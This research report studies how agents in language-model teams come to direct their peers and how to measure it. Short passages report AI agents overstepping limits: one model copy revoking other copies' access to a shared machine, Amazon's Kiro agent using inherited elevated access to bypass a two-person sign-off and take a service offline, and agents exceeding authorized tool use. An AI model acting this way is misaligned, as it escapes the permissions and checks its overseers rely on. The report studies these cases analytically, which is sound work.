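# Authority drift in teams of language-model agents: how some agents come to direct others, and what this does to the group's results

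## What authority means in a team of language-model agents

Authority drift is a change in which agent directs a team's work, without anyone having assigned the new director that job. For example, several agents may start a task as equals, but some hours later one of them is dividing up the work, telling the others what to try next and settling their disagreements, and the others go along with it. Researchers can study how often this happens, why, and whether it helps the team, but the answers depend heavily on what counts as authority, because several quite different things look alike in a message log.

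### Agents, teams and channels

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness writes the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of state and runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Such an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours with nobody directing it.

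A team is several of these agents working towards one goal, with some channel for communicating. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026), a study of teams of coding agents, treats messages and shared files as separate channels because they behave differently. A direct message reaches one agent, while a file stays in place and many agents can read it later, in any order. A forum has features of both, since agents address each other by name and every post remains for all to read.

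In a flat team, no agent has rank over another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran hundreds of such teams in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. Each agent had its own copy of the task and its own workspace, usually for 12 hours. It also had a small command-line tool for posting notes to a forum, listing their titles and reading a note in full. Each agent learned from a short addition to its prompt how many peers it had, and was asked there to share clear wins and clear failures with the measured score. Posting and reading were optional, and no agent was asked to organise anything. The team's score was the best verified submission of any member, so the common goal came from the task and the scoring.

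*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) describes the well-known early systems of 2023 and 2024, MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen, as prescribing roles through detailed prompts. MetaGPT assigns software-engineering jobs, and ChatDev simulates a software company. When the designer has already decided who does what, there is little unassigned authority to find, which probably explains why few people looked for it. Some current products still set roles in advance. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an agent team in Anthropic's coding tool has a lead session that coordinates peer sessions, although the peers can also message each other directly.

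One of the flat runs shows that an agent can start directing others without any such arrangement. Five agents, all on the same model (Qwen3.8-27B), had to find the hidden source of a groundwater contamination. Each answer consisted of nine numbers for properties such as position, concentration and start time, and a judge program scored it out of 100. Each agent could submit only once every two minutes. After about 85 minutes, agent_4 found a good region of the search space. Eight minutes later, agent_2 thanked it, listed the settings that everyone should hold fixed, took some of the remaining search directions for itself and corrected the values that agent_1 had planned to try.

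For five hours, agent_2 directed the team. It declared one direction closed for everyone, ran a single test to settle a dispute between two peers, and put the next steps in a queue with an agent named for each. The others followed it. In one case that Wang and colleagues traced through the logs, agent_2 assigned a step to agent_3, agent_3 opened the post and announced that it was starting, and the judge recorded the submission about five minutes after the order. Later agent_2 told agent_4 to wait, because the two had just wasted a slot by submitting the same configuration. agent_4's submissions dropped from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes while it waited, then rose to 8.3 afterwards. This run was chosen as an illustration and is not typical, since only five of 707 runs had a lasting leader.

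### Authority and its lookalikes

A directive is a message in which an agent tells a named peer, or the whole team, what to do or not to do. An agent has authority when others treat its directives as reasons to act, over and above the merits of their content. Most of the difficulty is in separating this added influence from the influence of the content itself.

In one episode of the groundwater run, a test result contradicted agent_1's model of the problem, and agent_1 withdrew the model and posted that agent_2's plan had been right. Evidence changed agent_1's mind, and the same result from any other peer should have had the same effect. In another episode, agent_4 was told to wait, and it stopped submitting and replied that it was standing by. This seems to have been partly deference, which means adopting an instruction or an answer because of who gave it. This is uncertain because the order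 came with a sensible reason, and nobody tested for deference by repeating the exchange with the same words under another agent's name.

Agreement alone is poor evidence of deference, because a group can side with a stubborn member without paying attention to rank. *Belief in Authority* (2026) took conversations among agents labelled as members of the general public and changed one agent's role name to an authoritative one. The group's opinions then leaned towards that agent, but agents with authoritative roles also gave way less often than ordinary ones did. The paper attributes the apparent bias to one agent holding its position while the others agree too easily.

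Teams can also coordinate without a leader. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store for named values, which the prompt presented as part of the agent's own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 by the digit sum of a number that only its partner had. Both agents checked the store and found it empty. Each then saved its own digit sum, 34 and 39, under the symbol that the task text used. They checked again, read each other's entries, and submitted the correct product, 1326, without any agent having told another to do anything.

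The agents' joint success depended on the shared store, as the control condition shows. When Abrahamsson and colleagues kept the interface identical but gave every agent a private store, joint success fell from 49 and 47 runs out of 50, in two independently built versions of the experiment, to none in either. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared medium stigmergy, a term first used for termites' nest-building. In the run, a third agent also used the store without deferring to what it found there. While working on a number sequence, it read a value that another agent had stored under the same name, noted that the value was wrong for its own task and submitted its own answer.

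Habits can spread without a leader in much the same way. On the groundwater task, 86% of the flat teams in Wang and colleagues' study began announcing experiments before running them, so that nobody duplicated them. Once one agent started doing this, 88% of its teammates followed. Such a convention constrains every agent without giving any of them authority over the others.

Expertise also does not always come with authority. In the groundwater run, agent_4 made the discovery, but agent_2 gave the orders. Across the forum posts on that task and one other, the agent with the best score at the time received 17.5% of the team's agreements and 17.5% of its rejections, so having the best score did not by itself win agreement. A team can ignore an agent that is right, and an agent can direct the search competently without having found anything.

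Finally, authority is distinct from technical permissions. agent_2 had the same tools as its peers and could not block agent_4's submissions, but a forum post was enough to direct agent_4. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the opposite case. Three copies of one model received conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages, and in many runs one copy ended the conflict by revoking the others' access to the machine. The others stopped because they could not continue, without having accepted any directive. The winner controlled the machine but had no authority over the other copies, which were hardly a team to begin with. An orchestrator, an agent through which the system routes all assignments and reports, has authority that the designer has built into the channel.

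### Formal and real authority

A distinction from organisational economics fits these cases well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have rights over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may in turn control the board, and they often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

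Their model has a superior and a subordinate (the paper calls the subordinate "the agent", in the economist's sense of the word). The superior holds the formal right to choose a project. Each of them can spend effort to find out which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

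u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

In the middle term, the subordinate has real authority because the superior is uninformed, he is informed, and his proposal goes through. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the subordinate effectively decides 72% of the time, although he has no right to decide anything. If E rises to 0.8, his share falls to 18%, even though the formal arrangement hasn't changed. In this model, overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate because they leave the superior less able to find things out for herself. How much she loses depends on α. If their interests match completely, a project she approves without checking is worth as much to her as one she chose.

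The distinction applies to teams of language-model agents, but the mechanism applies only partly. In a firm, real authority moves between a superior and her subordinates, whereas in a flat team it develops among equals while the user or designer keeps the right to decide. The model also doesn't establish that peers follow agent_2 because they lack information, since they were reading the same forum as agent_2.

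An agent can also have formal authority without much real authority. In half of their comparison, Destefanis and Aste used a named coordinator, an agent whose prompt called it the coordinator but gave it no further power. The other agents' prompts did not mention the title. No communication hub formed around the coordinator. This does not quite prove that it lacked authority, since an agent could in principle direct a team with a few well-placed broadcasts. Anthropic tried a stronger appointment, a "CEO hierarchy" prompt that named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, so the whole team knew about its formal authority.

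### When authority has drifted

Authority drift occurs when an agent issues directives, its peers act on them, and no user, designer or agreed procedure gave it that role. The agent is usually a self-appointed coordinator, one that starts organising its peers' work without being asked. Since drift is a change within a run, it can also end before the run does. For example, agent_2 began posting coordinating messages 1.6 hours into the run and stopped at 6.7 hours, with almost half of the run left.

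The conditions are easy to apply to agent_2. Other cases put more strain on them.

If an agent that nobody assigned to lead announces "I will coordinate" and the others carry on as before, it has not gained authority. It may well have issued directives, but no peer acted on them. A log of leadership language alone would wrongly show a shift in authority. El Kandoussi's study, which attaches a "lead" flag to individual messages in groups without assigned roles, records attempts to lead whether or not they succeed.

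A shared task list is harder to classify. If the agent that keeps it only records who is doing what, the list works like the arithmetic agents' store. If the keeper writes names beside the items and its peers take the items assigned to them, the list is a set of directives in another format. The difficult case is in between, when the keeper assigns nobody but decides which items go on the list. Under the three conditions, that agent has influence but no authority, even though it may shape the work more than any agent that gives orders. One could fairly object that this puts the line in the wrong place, but it has a practical advantage, since someone reading the log can check whether the conditions are met.

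Agents may also copy a teammate that posts first, even if it hasn't told them to do anything. In a nine-agent run by Wang and colleagues, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new configuration within ten minutes of its post. They were copying a result with a score attached, and the peer had not told them to. Agents can also appear to copy each other when they haven't. In an early version of a game-building experiment at Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same time gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents built on the same model are so similar that a whole team can make the same choice without any agent following another.

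An agent can gain authority because the others ask it to decide. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024) compared disorganised teams with teams under an appointed leader and teams whose agents chose their own leader. An elected leader holds an assigned role, because an election is an agreed procedure. A single message such as "you pick" hands over only one decision. But if such requests keep coming and the rest of the team acts on the replies, authority has drifted to that agent, even though the team never voted and the agent never volunteered.

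The last case is a named coordinator that was only meant to schedule work but begins to approve it. This is authority drift even though the coordinator has an assigned role, because a role only authorizes the kinds of directive its assignment covers. In Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a worker lets a boss select his actions, but only within a limited "area of acceptance". If the coordinator tells its peers that no work counts as finished until it has signed off, and they start waiting for its approval, that area has grown although nobody outside the team enlarged it.

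### The same phrase in computer security

Security writers use "authority drift" in a different sense from this report. Netskope's *AI Authority Drift* (2026), a vendor's article, applies the term to an agent whose permissions expand beyond what anyone originally approved, for instance because a developer gives it another tool or it inherits the access of a system it connects to. NHI Management Group's glossary entry *Agent authority drift* defines the term in nearly the same way. Drift in this sense can happen to a single agent and doesn't require other agents to follow it.

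Researchers use related terms for the security problem. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents overstep their boundaries during multi-step tool use. The behaviour was persistent, appearing in roughly 83 to 86% of repeated runs of tasks that had produced it at least once. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses "overextension of delegated authority" for permissions that users grant for one purpose and that gradually extend to others. One of its examples is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the usual two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

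Researchers do not yet seem to have a settled name for the shift among peers. From here on, this report uses "authority drift" to mean that shift, a change in who directs whom. An agent can drift in both senses, as when a scheduling coordinator starts approving its peers' code and, along the way, gains permission to merge it.

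## How to measure whether an agent has taken charge

The easiest way to look for a leader is to search the message log for claims such as "I'll coordinate". This search counts failed attempts to lead and misses agents that lead without announcing it. For example, in the posts that Wang and colleagues quote from the groundwater run, agent_2 never calls itself a leader. It opens its first organising post with the word "Coordination" and then sets out who should test what.

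An agent's share of the team's instructions is better evidence, because it reflects what the agent did. agent_2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions that named a teammate, or 55%. Some agent always ranks first, typically with about a third of the instructions, so only a much larger share is worth investigating.

An agent's share of directives depends on which messages count as directives. Wang and colleagues counted instructions to named teammates, which leaves out agent_2's rulings for the whole team, such as when it announced that one search direction was closed for everyone. A total for the whole run also doesn't show when the directives were sent. Calculating the share for each hour would be better, but 56 directives over 12 hours average fewer than five an hour, which is too few to show a trend.

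Counting messages is a poor substitute for reading them when judging whether an agent has taken charge. In eight-agent teams studied by Destefanis and Aste, four agents held parts of a specification and four held none of it. The four with none sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) tested 248 people as leaders of both human and AI teams, and found that success was associated with asking more questions but not with the number of words a leader used.

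### Whether the others comply

The next step is to check what the recipients did. Besides the posts, Wang and colleagues had the judge's log of every submission and the forum's log of who opened which post. When agent_2's teammates reported results for the steps it had assigned, the judge's log contained a matching submission made 0.8 to 2.2 minutes before each report.

Agents don't always do what they announce, so it helps to check their announcements against their actions. In two other runs on the same task, Wang and colleagues could match each reserved experiment to the submissions. In 43% of cases the agent reserved something new and tried it within two minutes, while in a third a teammate had already tried the same thing minutes before.

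The harder problem is telling whether an agent followed an instruction or was going to do the same thing anyway. When agent_2 first divided the work, it assigned agent_1 six tests that agent_1 had already announced, and asked for a different value of one setting. If agent_1 ran the six tests, it was following its own plan, so only the changed setting could show compliance. The later order to agent_4 to stop submitting is much stronger evidence, since agent_4 had been submitting steadily until then.

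Share of directives and compliance can point to different leaders. The following tally for a five-agent team is invented:

| Agent (invented) | Directives sent | Share of all directives | Carried out | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60% | 6 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 25% | 9 | 90% |
| C | 3 | 7.5% | 2 | 67% |
| D | 2 | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | 100% |

A gives most of the orders, but its peers ignore three quarters of them. E has a perfect compliance rate but made only one request. B's peers carried out nine of its directives, more than any other agent's. Suppose that six of those nine told peers to do what they had already announced, while all six of A's successful directives made peers drop their own plans. Then A changed what its peers did six times and B only three times, so A looks like the leader by that count.

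The relevant count is therefore of directives that changed what the recipient was about to do. This requires a record of the recipient's plans. Most teams on the groundwater task happened to create one by announcing experiments in advance, but on nearly all the other tasks at most 20% of teams made a habit of this.

### Who decides what is a directive

Both counts depend on somebody classifying the messages. Wang and colleagues had 166,831 posts from 707 runs, too many to read, so they searched for telltale words, read samples of the hits and narrowed the search until it caught the behaviour they wanted. The word "claim", for example, marks a reservation in one post but means an assertion in another ("agent_7's claim was wrong"). They describe the resulting counts as approximate.

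A language model could tell those two uses apart, so it is the obvious replacement for a word search. Researchers already use models for similar judgements. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had one rate the similarity of pairs of fictional characters from 0 to 10. Riedl concedes that the ratings are subjective but notes that the model was reading standardised, detailed descriptions. Forum posts are very different from those descriptions. They contain about three times as many capitalised tags as the same model's writing when it works alone, and fewer ordinary connecting words. They also get denser during the run, with numbers rising from 13% to 18% of the text. If the model labelling the posts misreads dense ones more often, its errors will increase over the run and could look like a change in who is leading.

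Even a small error rate is a problem because directives are rare. The groundwater run has 494 posts and 56 named instructions, so at least 438 posts contain none. A coder that wrongly flagged 5% of those would add about 22 false directives, most of them probably credited to whichever agent posts the most. Before trusting such a coder, researchers would want people to label a sample of posts with the agents' names hidden. They would then compare the coder's error rates across agents and between the early and late parts of the run, because a single figure for overall agreement would hide those differences.

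### Position in the message network

Destefanis and Aste avoid the classification problem by ignoring the content of messages. They turn each run into a temporal network, a diagram of who contacted whom and when. Agents and files are both nodes. A message is an arrow from one agent to another, a write is an arrow from an agent to a file, and a read is an arrow from the file to an agent. Each arrow has a time, a size in bytes and an estimate of the tokens used, which are the units of text that a model processes.

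Each agent runs as a separate process and sends messages through a tool that logs the sender, recipient and time. When the team finishes, one program tests the team's code and another builds the network from the logs. The main collection contains 1,902 graded runs, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with teams of up to sixteen agents writing small Python programs. In the *distributed* task, each agent has part of one specification and the team has to combine the parts. In the *chained* task, each agent is responsible for some steps of a pipeline and has to agree with its neighbours on what passes between them.

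Treating files as nodes in the network helps in studying authority, because an agent can direct a team by writing a plan that the others read. The network would show this as one write followed by many reads. It wouldn't show whether the file contained orders or test data, and it omits files that agents open through the command line.

To look for a hub, meaning an agent on which the messages concentrate, Destefanis and Aste used a disparity filter on the messages between agents. The method comes from Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, who used it to find the important routes in the US airport network. It keeps a connection only if it carries a surprisingly large part of one agent's traffic. In its standard form, the filter keeps a connection if

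(1 − w/s)^(k−1) < 0.05

where w is the number of messages on the connection, s is the total number of messages the agent sent, and k is the number of peers it wrote to. The formula comes from a simple picture of chance. Take a stick of length 1 and break it at k − 1 random points, which gives one piece for each peer. The probability that a given piece is at least w/s long is (1 − w/s)^(k−1). If that probability is below 5%, random splitting is an unlikely explanation for so large a share.

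Suppose an agent has 7 peers and sends 40 messages, 20 of them to one peer. The value for that connection is (1 − 0.5)^6, or about 0.016, so the filter keeps it. If the agent spreads its messages evenly, each connection has a value of (1 − 1/7)^6, or about 0.40, and the filter drops them all. Sending 400 messages instead of 40 doesn't change these values. If an agent broadcasts orders evenly to its whole team, the filter therefore keeps none of its outgoing connections.

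The filter can still detect such an agent through its peers' traffic. Serrano and colleagues test sent and received traffic separately and keep a connection if it is significant for either party. If a peer gets six messages from the coordinator and one from each of six others, the coordinator's share is half and the connection stays. The filter finds regional airport hubs in Alaska the same way, because a small airport sends most of its passengers to one hub, even if they are a tiny part of the hub's own traffic. In a toy example in *backbone* (2022), a paper on a software package for such filters, filtering also keeps a hub-and-spoke pattern that a cut-off at the average weight handles badly.

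But the filter can miss the most complete hierarchy, a perfect star in which every message goes to or from the leader. When an agent has only one contact, that connection always carries 100% of the agent's traffic, so Serrano and colleagues judge it only from the other end. If seven workers exchange messages only with their leader, and equally often, each connection carries one seventh of the leader's traffic. The filter deletes all seven connections because none carries more than the others.

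This measure is also insensitive in small teams. To count, a connection must carry about 39% of an agent's messages when the agent has seven peers, but 63% when it has four. Wang and colleagues found only a few lasting leaders, all in small teams. A leader that divides work among four peers has no reason to send nearly two thirds of its messages to one of them.

Destefanis and Aste found that in eight-agent teams, with or without a named coordinator, the filter kept none of 1,170 connections on the distributed task and 2 of 1,077 on the chained task. If the agents had split their messages at random, the filter should have kept about one connection in twenty, or roughly 58 of the 1,170, so they spread their messages more evenly than chance would. The perfect-star problem doesn't explain this result, at least on the distributed task, because the average agent in a flat team there had repeated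 contact with 5.5 of its 7 possible partners, compared with 1.75 in an eight-agent star.

This is good evidence that no agent was central to the messaging, though a leader could still have directed the team through broadcasts or a file. The largest teams sent so few messages to named agents that there was hardly a network to filter. Of twenty runs with sixteen agents and no file mandate, twelve used only broadcasts to the whole team.

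When a designer appoints a lead, messages can centre on that agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), workers sent their appointed lead between 6.8 and 14.2 messages per task and sent each other at most 0.7. Yet in one configuration, the workers' most common question was where to find a reference program after their own build had overwritten it. An agent can be at the centre of the network because others ask it for help, so measures of its position need to be read together with whether others follow its instructions.

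### How repeatable the measurements are

All of these counts can change a great deal when the same team repeats the same task. Destefanis and Aste collected their flat-team runs twice, with identical prompts and the same model version. They grouped runs with the same settings into cells of ten, which gave 27 matched pairs for each task. On the distributed task, 13 of the 27 pairs differed significantly in the number of messages, even after correction for multiple comparisons. In one pair, the teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

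On the chained task, no pair differed after the same correction, and average message counts typically changed by about 7%. Destefanis and Aste attribute this to how much freedom the task leaves the agents. In a pipeline, each agent more or less has to talk to its neighbours, while a team assembling a specification can organise itself in many ways. The two collections overlapped in time, so a gradual change in the model is an unlikely explanation.

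This makes authority drift harder to measure, because leaders have the most room to emerge in tasks that leave a team free to organise itself. A leader may emerge in one run but not the next, and even ten runs may be too few to estimate how common leaders are under given settings. Some patterns may be more stable. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), which imposed leadership styles on teams, reports that behavioural differences, such as how firmly a group sticks to its majority's answer, recurred even when the accuracy rankings changed. Nobody has shown the same for leaders that appoint themselves.

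### Lasting roles without orders

An agent that has taken charge should behave differently from its peers for some time, and Riedl's study offers a way to test for lasting differences. In its main experiments, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't send messages or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total tends to swing between too high and too low, so it helps if some agents adjust differently.

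Riedl measures how far each guess is from an equal share of the target and fits three statistical models to these differences. The first model lets guesses vary only by round. The second adds a constant for each agent, so that one agent can guess persistently high and another persistently low. The third also lets each agent's guesses change at their own rate over the rounds. If the second or third model fits significantly better than the one before it, the agents differ consistently.

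One of Riedl's information-theoretic measures is *synergy*, the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. To test whether synergy depends on which agent makes which guess, Riedl shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total for each round the same but removes any lasting individual roles. If synergy is higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, it depends on particular agents keeping particular roles.

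Differences between agents were more common when Riedl gave each agent a fictional personality, and more common still when the prompt also told agents to think about what the others might do. These differences didn't necessarily help the group solve the game. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 86% of groups given the plain prompt showed significant differences, but only 11% solved the game.

None of these differences amounts to authority, because no agent could give an order. Agents that can talk may also specialise without anyone taking charge. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents left to divide the work themselves settled into separate jobs. One gathered food and supplies, for example, while another made tools and located the stronghold. The food gatherer also influenced the others without having authority over them. It warned them about a fault in a crafting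 tool, and its fix ended up in 655 programs written by all four.

Riedl's models would be more informative about authority if they used the number of an agent's directives that its peers carried out each hour instead of the guesses. A high constant would indicate an agent that led throughout, and an upward slope would indicate one that was taking over, which is close to the definition of authority drift. Riedl did not try this, and it would need models suited to small counts.

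### Removing the agent

The strongest test is to remove the suspected leader and see what changes. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and they describe the groundwater run as an observation, not a causal claim. The run contains a rough substitute, because agent_2 stopped organising with almost half the time left. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 in the five hours when agent_2 was directing it, and then to 73.05 by the end. The team could therefore make progress without new orders, but agent_2 may still have been necessary, since the others could still use the search plan it had left behind.

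A proper test would save the state of the team when one agent seems to be in charge, then run many continuations from that point. In some, the agent would carry on as before. In others, it would keep working but be unable to post directives. Removing the agent altogether would mix the effect of losing its directives with the effect of losing its submissions, because submissions on the groundwater task are limited per agent and a team of five would lose a fifth of them. A third set of continuations should block an ordinary member's directives in the same way, to show how much silencing any member hurts the team's results. To isolate deference, experimenters could also deliver the leader's directives word for word under another agent's name.

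The test needs many repetitions because runs vary so much. Destefanis and Aste estimate that a success rate measured over ten runs has a margin of error of about thirty percentage points. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of one agent at about $18 for a 12-hour run. At that rate, twenty full-length runs of a five-agent team in each of the three conditions would cost about $5,400.

Removing an agent can still lead the experimenter to overestimate or underestimate its authority. In the distributed task, a team that loses the only agent holding the sorting rule will probably fail, even if that agent never gave an order. If another agent takes over within minutes, the score may hardly change even though the removed agent had real authority. The experimenter would have to check who gives directives after the removal and whether anyone follows them, as well as the final score.

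## How often agents take charge unasked

Few agents seem to make themselves lasting leaders in teams without assigned roles. In the largest available count, Wang and colleagues searched the forum posts of 707 runs of such teams, all on the model Qwen3.8-27B, for instructions addressed to a named teammate. They found eight or more such instructions in 149 runs (21%), but one agent gave most of the instructions over the whole run in only five.

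Instructions of any kind were fairly rare. The average run had 236 posts, but in almost four out of five runs the agents gave fewer than eight named instructions. They mostly posted what they had tried and what it scored, and let the others decide how to respond.

The most directive agent typically gives about a third of the instructions, which can easily happen by chance. If ten agents sent a total of eight instructions at random, the busiest would send 30% of them on average. A third is therefore unremarkable in a team of ten that gives few instructions, but it would be stronger evidence that one agent had taken charge if the team gave fifty.

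The count probably misses some leaders. The leader in the groundwater run, agent_2, qualified even though it stopped organising with almost half the run left, so the test seems to depend on an agent's share of all the instructions given in a run. An agent that led for two hours and then fell silent would not qualify if its teammates gave enough instructions later. An agent that led mainly through announcements to the whole team would not qualify either. Short spells of authority drift could therefore be much more common than five in 707.

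### The task and the prompt

All five leaders appeared on the groundwater task, in roughly 5% of its 100 or so runs. The other 600 or so of the 707 runs had none. If leaders were equally likely on every task, the chance of finding all five on this one would be below 1 in 10,000. The overall rate of 0.7% therefore averages one task where leaders occasionally emerge with ten where they almost never do.

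The two-minute wait between submissions can't be the whole reason, because three of the other tasks had the same wait. All five teams were also small, and one agent reaches a majority more easily when it has few teammates, since an equal share in a team of three is already 33%. The next section discusses possible explanations.

The prompt may have reduced the number of leaders. Wang and colleagues told each agent that it and its peers were "independently attacking this exact task", each with its own history. An agent that takes this literally has no reason to organise the others. Teams told to make one joint product might have more leaders, but the coding teams described earlier had to build one program together and showed no communication hubs either.

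*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) points the same way. It reports that roles were almost never stable among agents left to organise themselves, and argues that an agent takes on a role in response to the current task. A language model can switch from architect to analyst and back without the retraining a person would need. If the same is true of organising other agents' work, we would expect many agents to do a little of it and few to keep doing it. But the paper's examples are professional roles, and an agent could change those constantly while still giving all the orders.

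### One run with a lasting leader

Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full, the five-agent run led by agent_2. Agent_2 began making rules within minutes of taking over the planning. At 1.63 hours it warned everyone against raising one coordinate of the source, because a test there had scored only 5.7. It also used a single test to settle a dispute between agent_0 and agent_1 over the same coordinate. It announced in advance what each possible result would mean for each of them, and posted the outcome seven minutes later.

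By the third hour, the team was improving its scores in small steps, which agent_2 assigned through its queue. When a new result came in four minutes later, agent_2 revised the queue. The other agents cited agent_2's posts by number when they explained what they were about to do.

At 4.84 hours, agent_2 ordered agent_4 to wait. About fifty minutes later, agent_2 took over the step that agent_4 had been waiting to submit, and agent_4 also agreed to this. Over the whole run, the other agents named agent_2 in 302 posts, more than any other agent. Agent_4, which had made the discovery, came second with 248, so it remained almost as prominent as the agent giving the orders.

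The team's best score rose throughout, but at very different speeds:

| Period | Best score | Gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 3.1 hours, agent_2 directing | 60.3 to 66.6 | 6.3 | about 4 |
| 3.1 to 6.7 hours, agent_2 directing | 66.6 to 67.9 | 1.3 | about 0.4 |
| 6.7 to 12 hours, no more coordinating posts from agent_2 | 67.9 to 73.05 | 5.2 | about 1 |

Most of the gain under agent_2 came in the first hour and a half. When it redrew the queue, it predicted that the ridge would peak at about 66.9, only 0.2 points above the best score at the time. So for a while, four other agents spent their time in the relay on very small steps. This doesn't necessarily mean that agent_2 was holding the team back, because a search often slows down near a local peak whoever organises it.

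The final ranking is also weak evidence that agent_2's leadership helped. The run finished fourth of ten five-agent runs on this task, and a team picked at random has a 40% chance of finishing fourth or better. Scores also vary widely for other reasons. Teams of ten on the same task had a standard deviation of 19.5 points, while the team gained 7.6 points during agent_2's five hours in charge. The team was already doing well when agent_2 took over, because agent_4 had made its discovery by then. Testing whether leading helped would require at least comparing the ranks of all five led teams with those of leaderless teams of the same size, and five teams would still be a very small sample.

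### Groups of seven different models

All the agents in that count were copies of one model. A mixed group might produce leaders more often, because one member could be more inclined to lead than the rest.

El Kandoussi put seven models into a group chat and gave them a fictional project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a deadline of three months. Each agent's two-line prompt gave its own neutral name, such as Agent-A, and the names of the others. The study has 208 runs across twelve conditions, with only 21 runs in the baseline.

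Two further models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every message, and a label counted only if both applied it. A message counted as leading if it assigned a task to a named peer. In one example, LLaMA 4 Maverick asks Agent-B to update the development environment and tells Agent-C to finish the payment integration by Thursday. The two labelling models agreed fairly well on this label, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. Agreement between Gemini and a person who labelled 609 of the messages was slightly higher, at 0.80.

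The models differed more than chance would explain in how often they led. They also differed in other habits; Kimi K2, for example, stood out for very short remarks without content and for comments on the conversation itself. Connection errors had kept Kimi K2 out of much of the conversation, but the difference in leading remained when El Kandoussi excluded that model from the analysis.

So some models hand out tasks more readily than others, but this doesn't show that any of them gained authority. Agent-B had no development environment to update, so there was no way to see whether it complied. El Kandoussi also reports that leading disappeared completely when each model worked alone, and takes this as evidence that it emerges from interaction. But a lone agent has no peer to give a task to, so for this label the result is true almost by definition.

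In another 21 runs, the agents saw each other's real model names. No model became dominant, and the others did not look to GPT-OSS 120B for direction, even though its name includes its size (120 billion parameters). Agents assigned fewer tasks to each other, agreed with each other by name less often and talked more about specific technologies. They also behaved more alike. El Kandoussi's similarity score, which is 1 when two agents' mixes of behaviour are identical, rose from an average of 0.56 to 0.77. Groups made up entirely of copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 0.85.

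The prompt mattered at least as much. With an empty prompt, the same mixed group scored 0.89, about as uniform as a group of copies. Removing only the list of peers did not change the score. Anyone claiming that one model is a natural leader would therefore need to specify the prompt.

The experiment also included a small test of how agents respond to a vacancy, because an eighth member of the group, DeepSeek R1, was no longer in service and answered every request with an error notice. In the baseline, the other agents reacted 13 times, in 6 of the 21 runs. In eight of these reactions an agent only noted the absence, in two an agent took over the missing member's work, and in three an agent redistributed it among the others. In most runs, no agent took the lead, even though having to reassign a missing member's work seems like an easy opportunity to do so.

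### A warehouse and a village

To take charge, an agent usually has to go beyond the job it was given, and models may differ in how readily they do that. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated warehouse with two agents. The Picker moves items from the shelves to a buffer, and the Packer ships them. An agent earns 10 points for each operation it completes and loses 0.1 points for each second it is idle. The Packer works faster than the Picker, so it keeps running out of items. It can then wait, as its role requires, or start picking items itself, which the simulation allows.

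Gemini 2.5 Flash left its role in nine of ten runs, four times from the start and five times at the second task. GPT-4o mini never did, even when waiting had lowered its score to −18.8. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten runs per model.

The result concerns agents leaving a role, which is different from taking charge. The two agents could not communicate, so neither could give the other orders, and each was trying to raise its own score. Huang and colleagues suggest that more capable models pursue rewards more flexibly, but comparing two models from different companies can't establish that, since they differ in much besides capability. The test also counts any picking by the Packer as a violation, whether or not it slowed the warehouse down, though a manager may want the Packer to help a slower colleague.

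In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that lasting authority emerges by itself in a simulated village. Its 18 agents, 12 in two families and 6 without a family, produce three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents discuss the work within their communities and propose how others should divide their labour, and then each agent decides how to divide its own. An agent has high "decision authority" if the others' labour closely matches what it proposed.

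Authority in this sense remained unequal over the 30 rounds. Agents that made more proposals to others had more authority. When all agents had the same skills, an increase of one standard deviation in proposals went with an increase of 0.82 standard deviations in authority. Neither the complexity of an agent's speeches nor its accumulated wealth made a clear difference.

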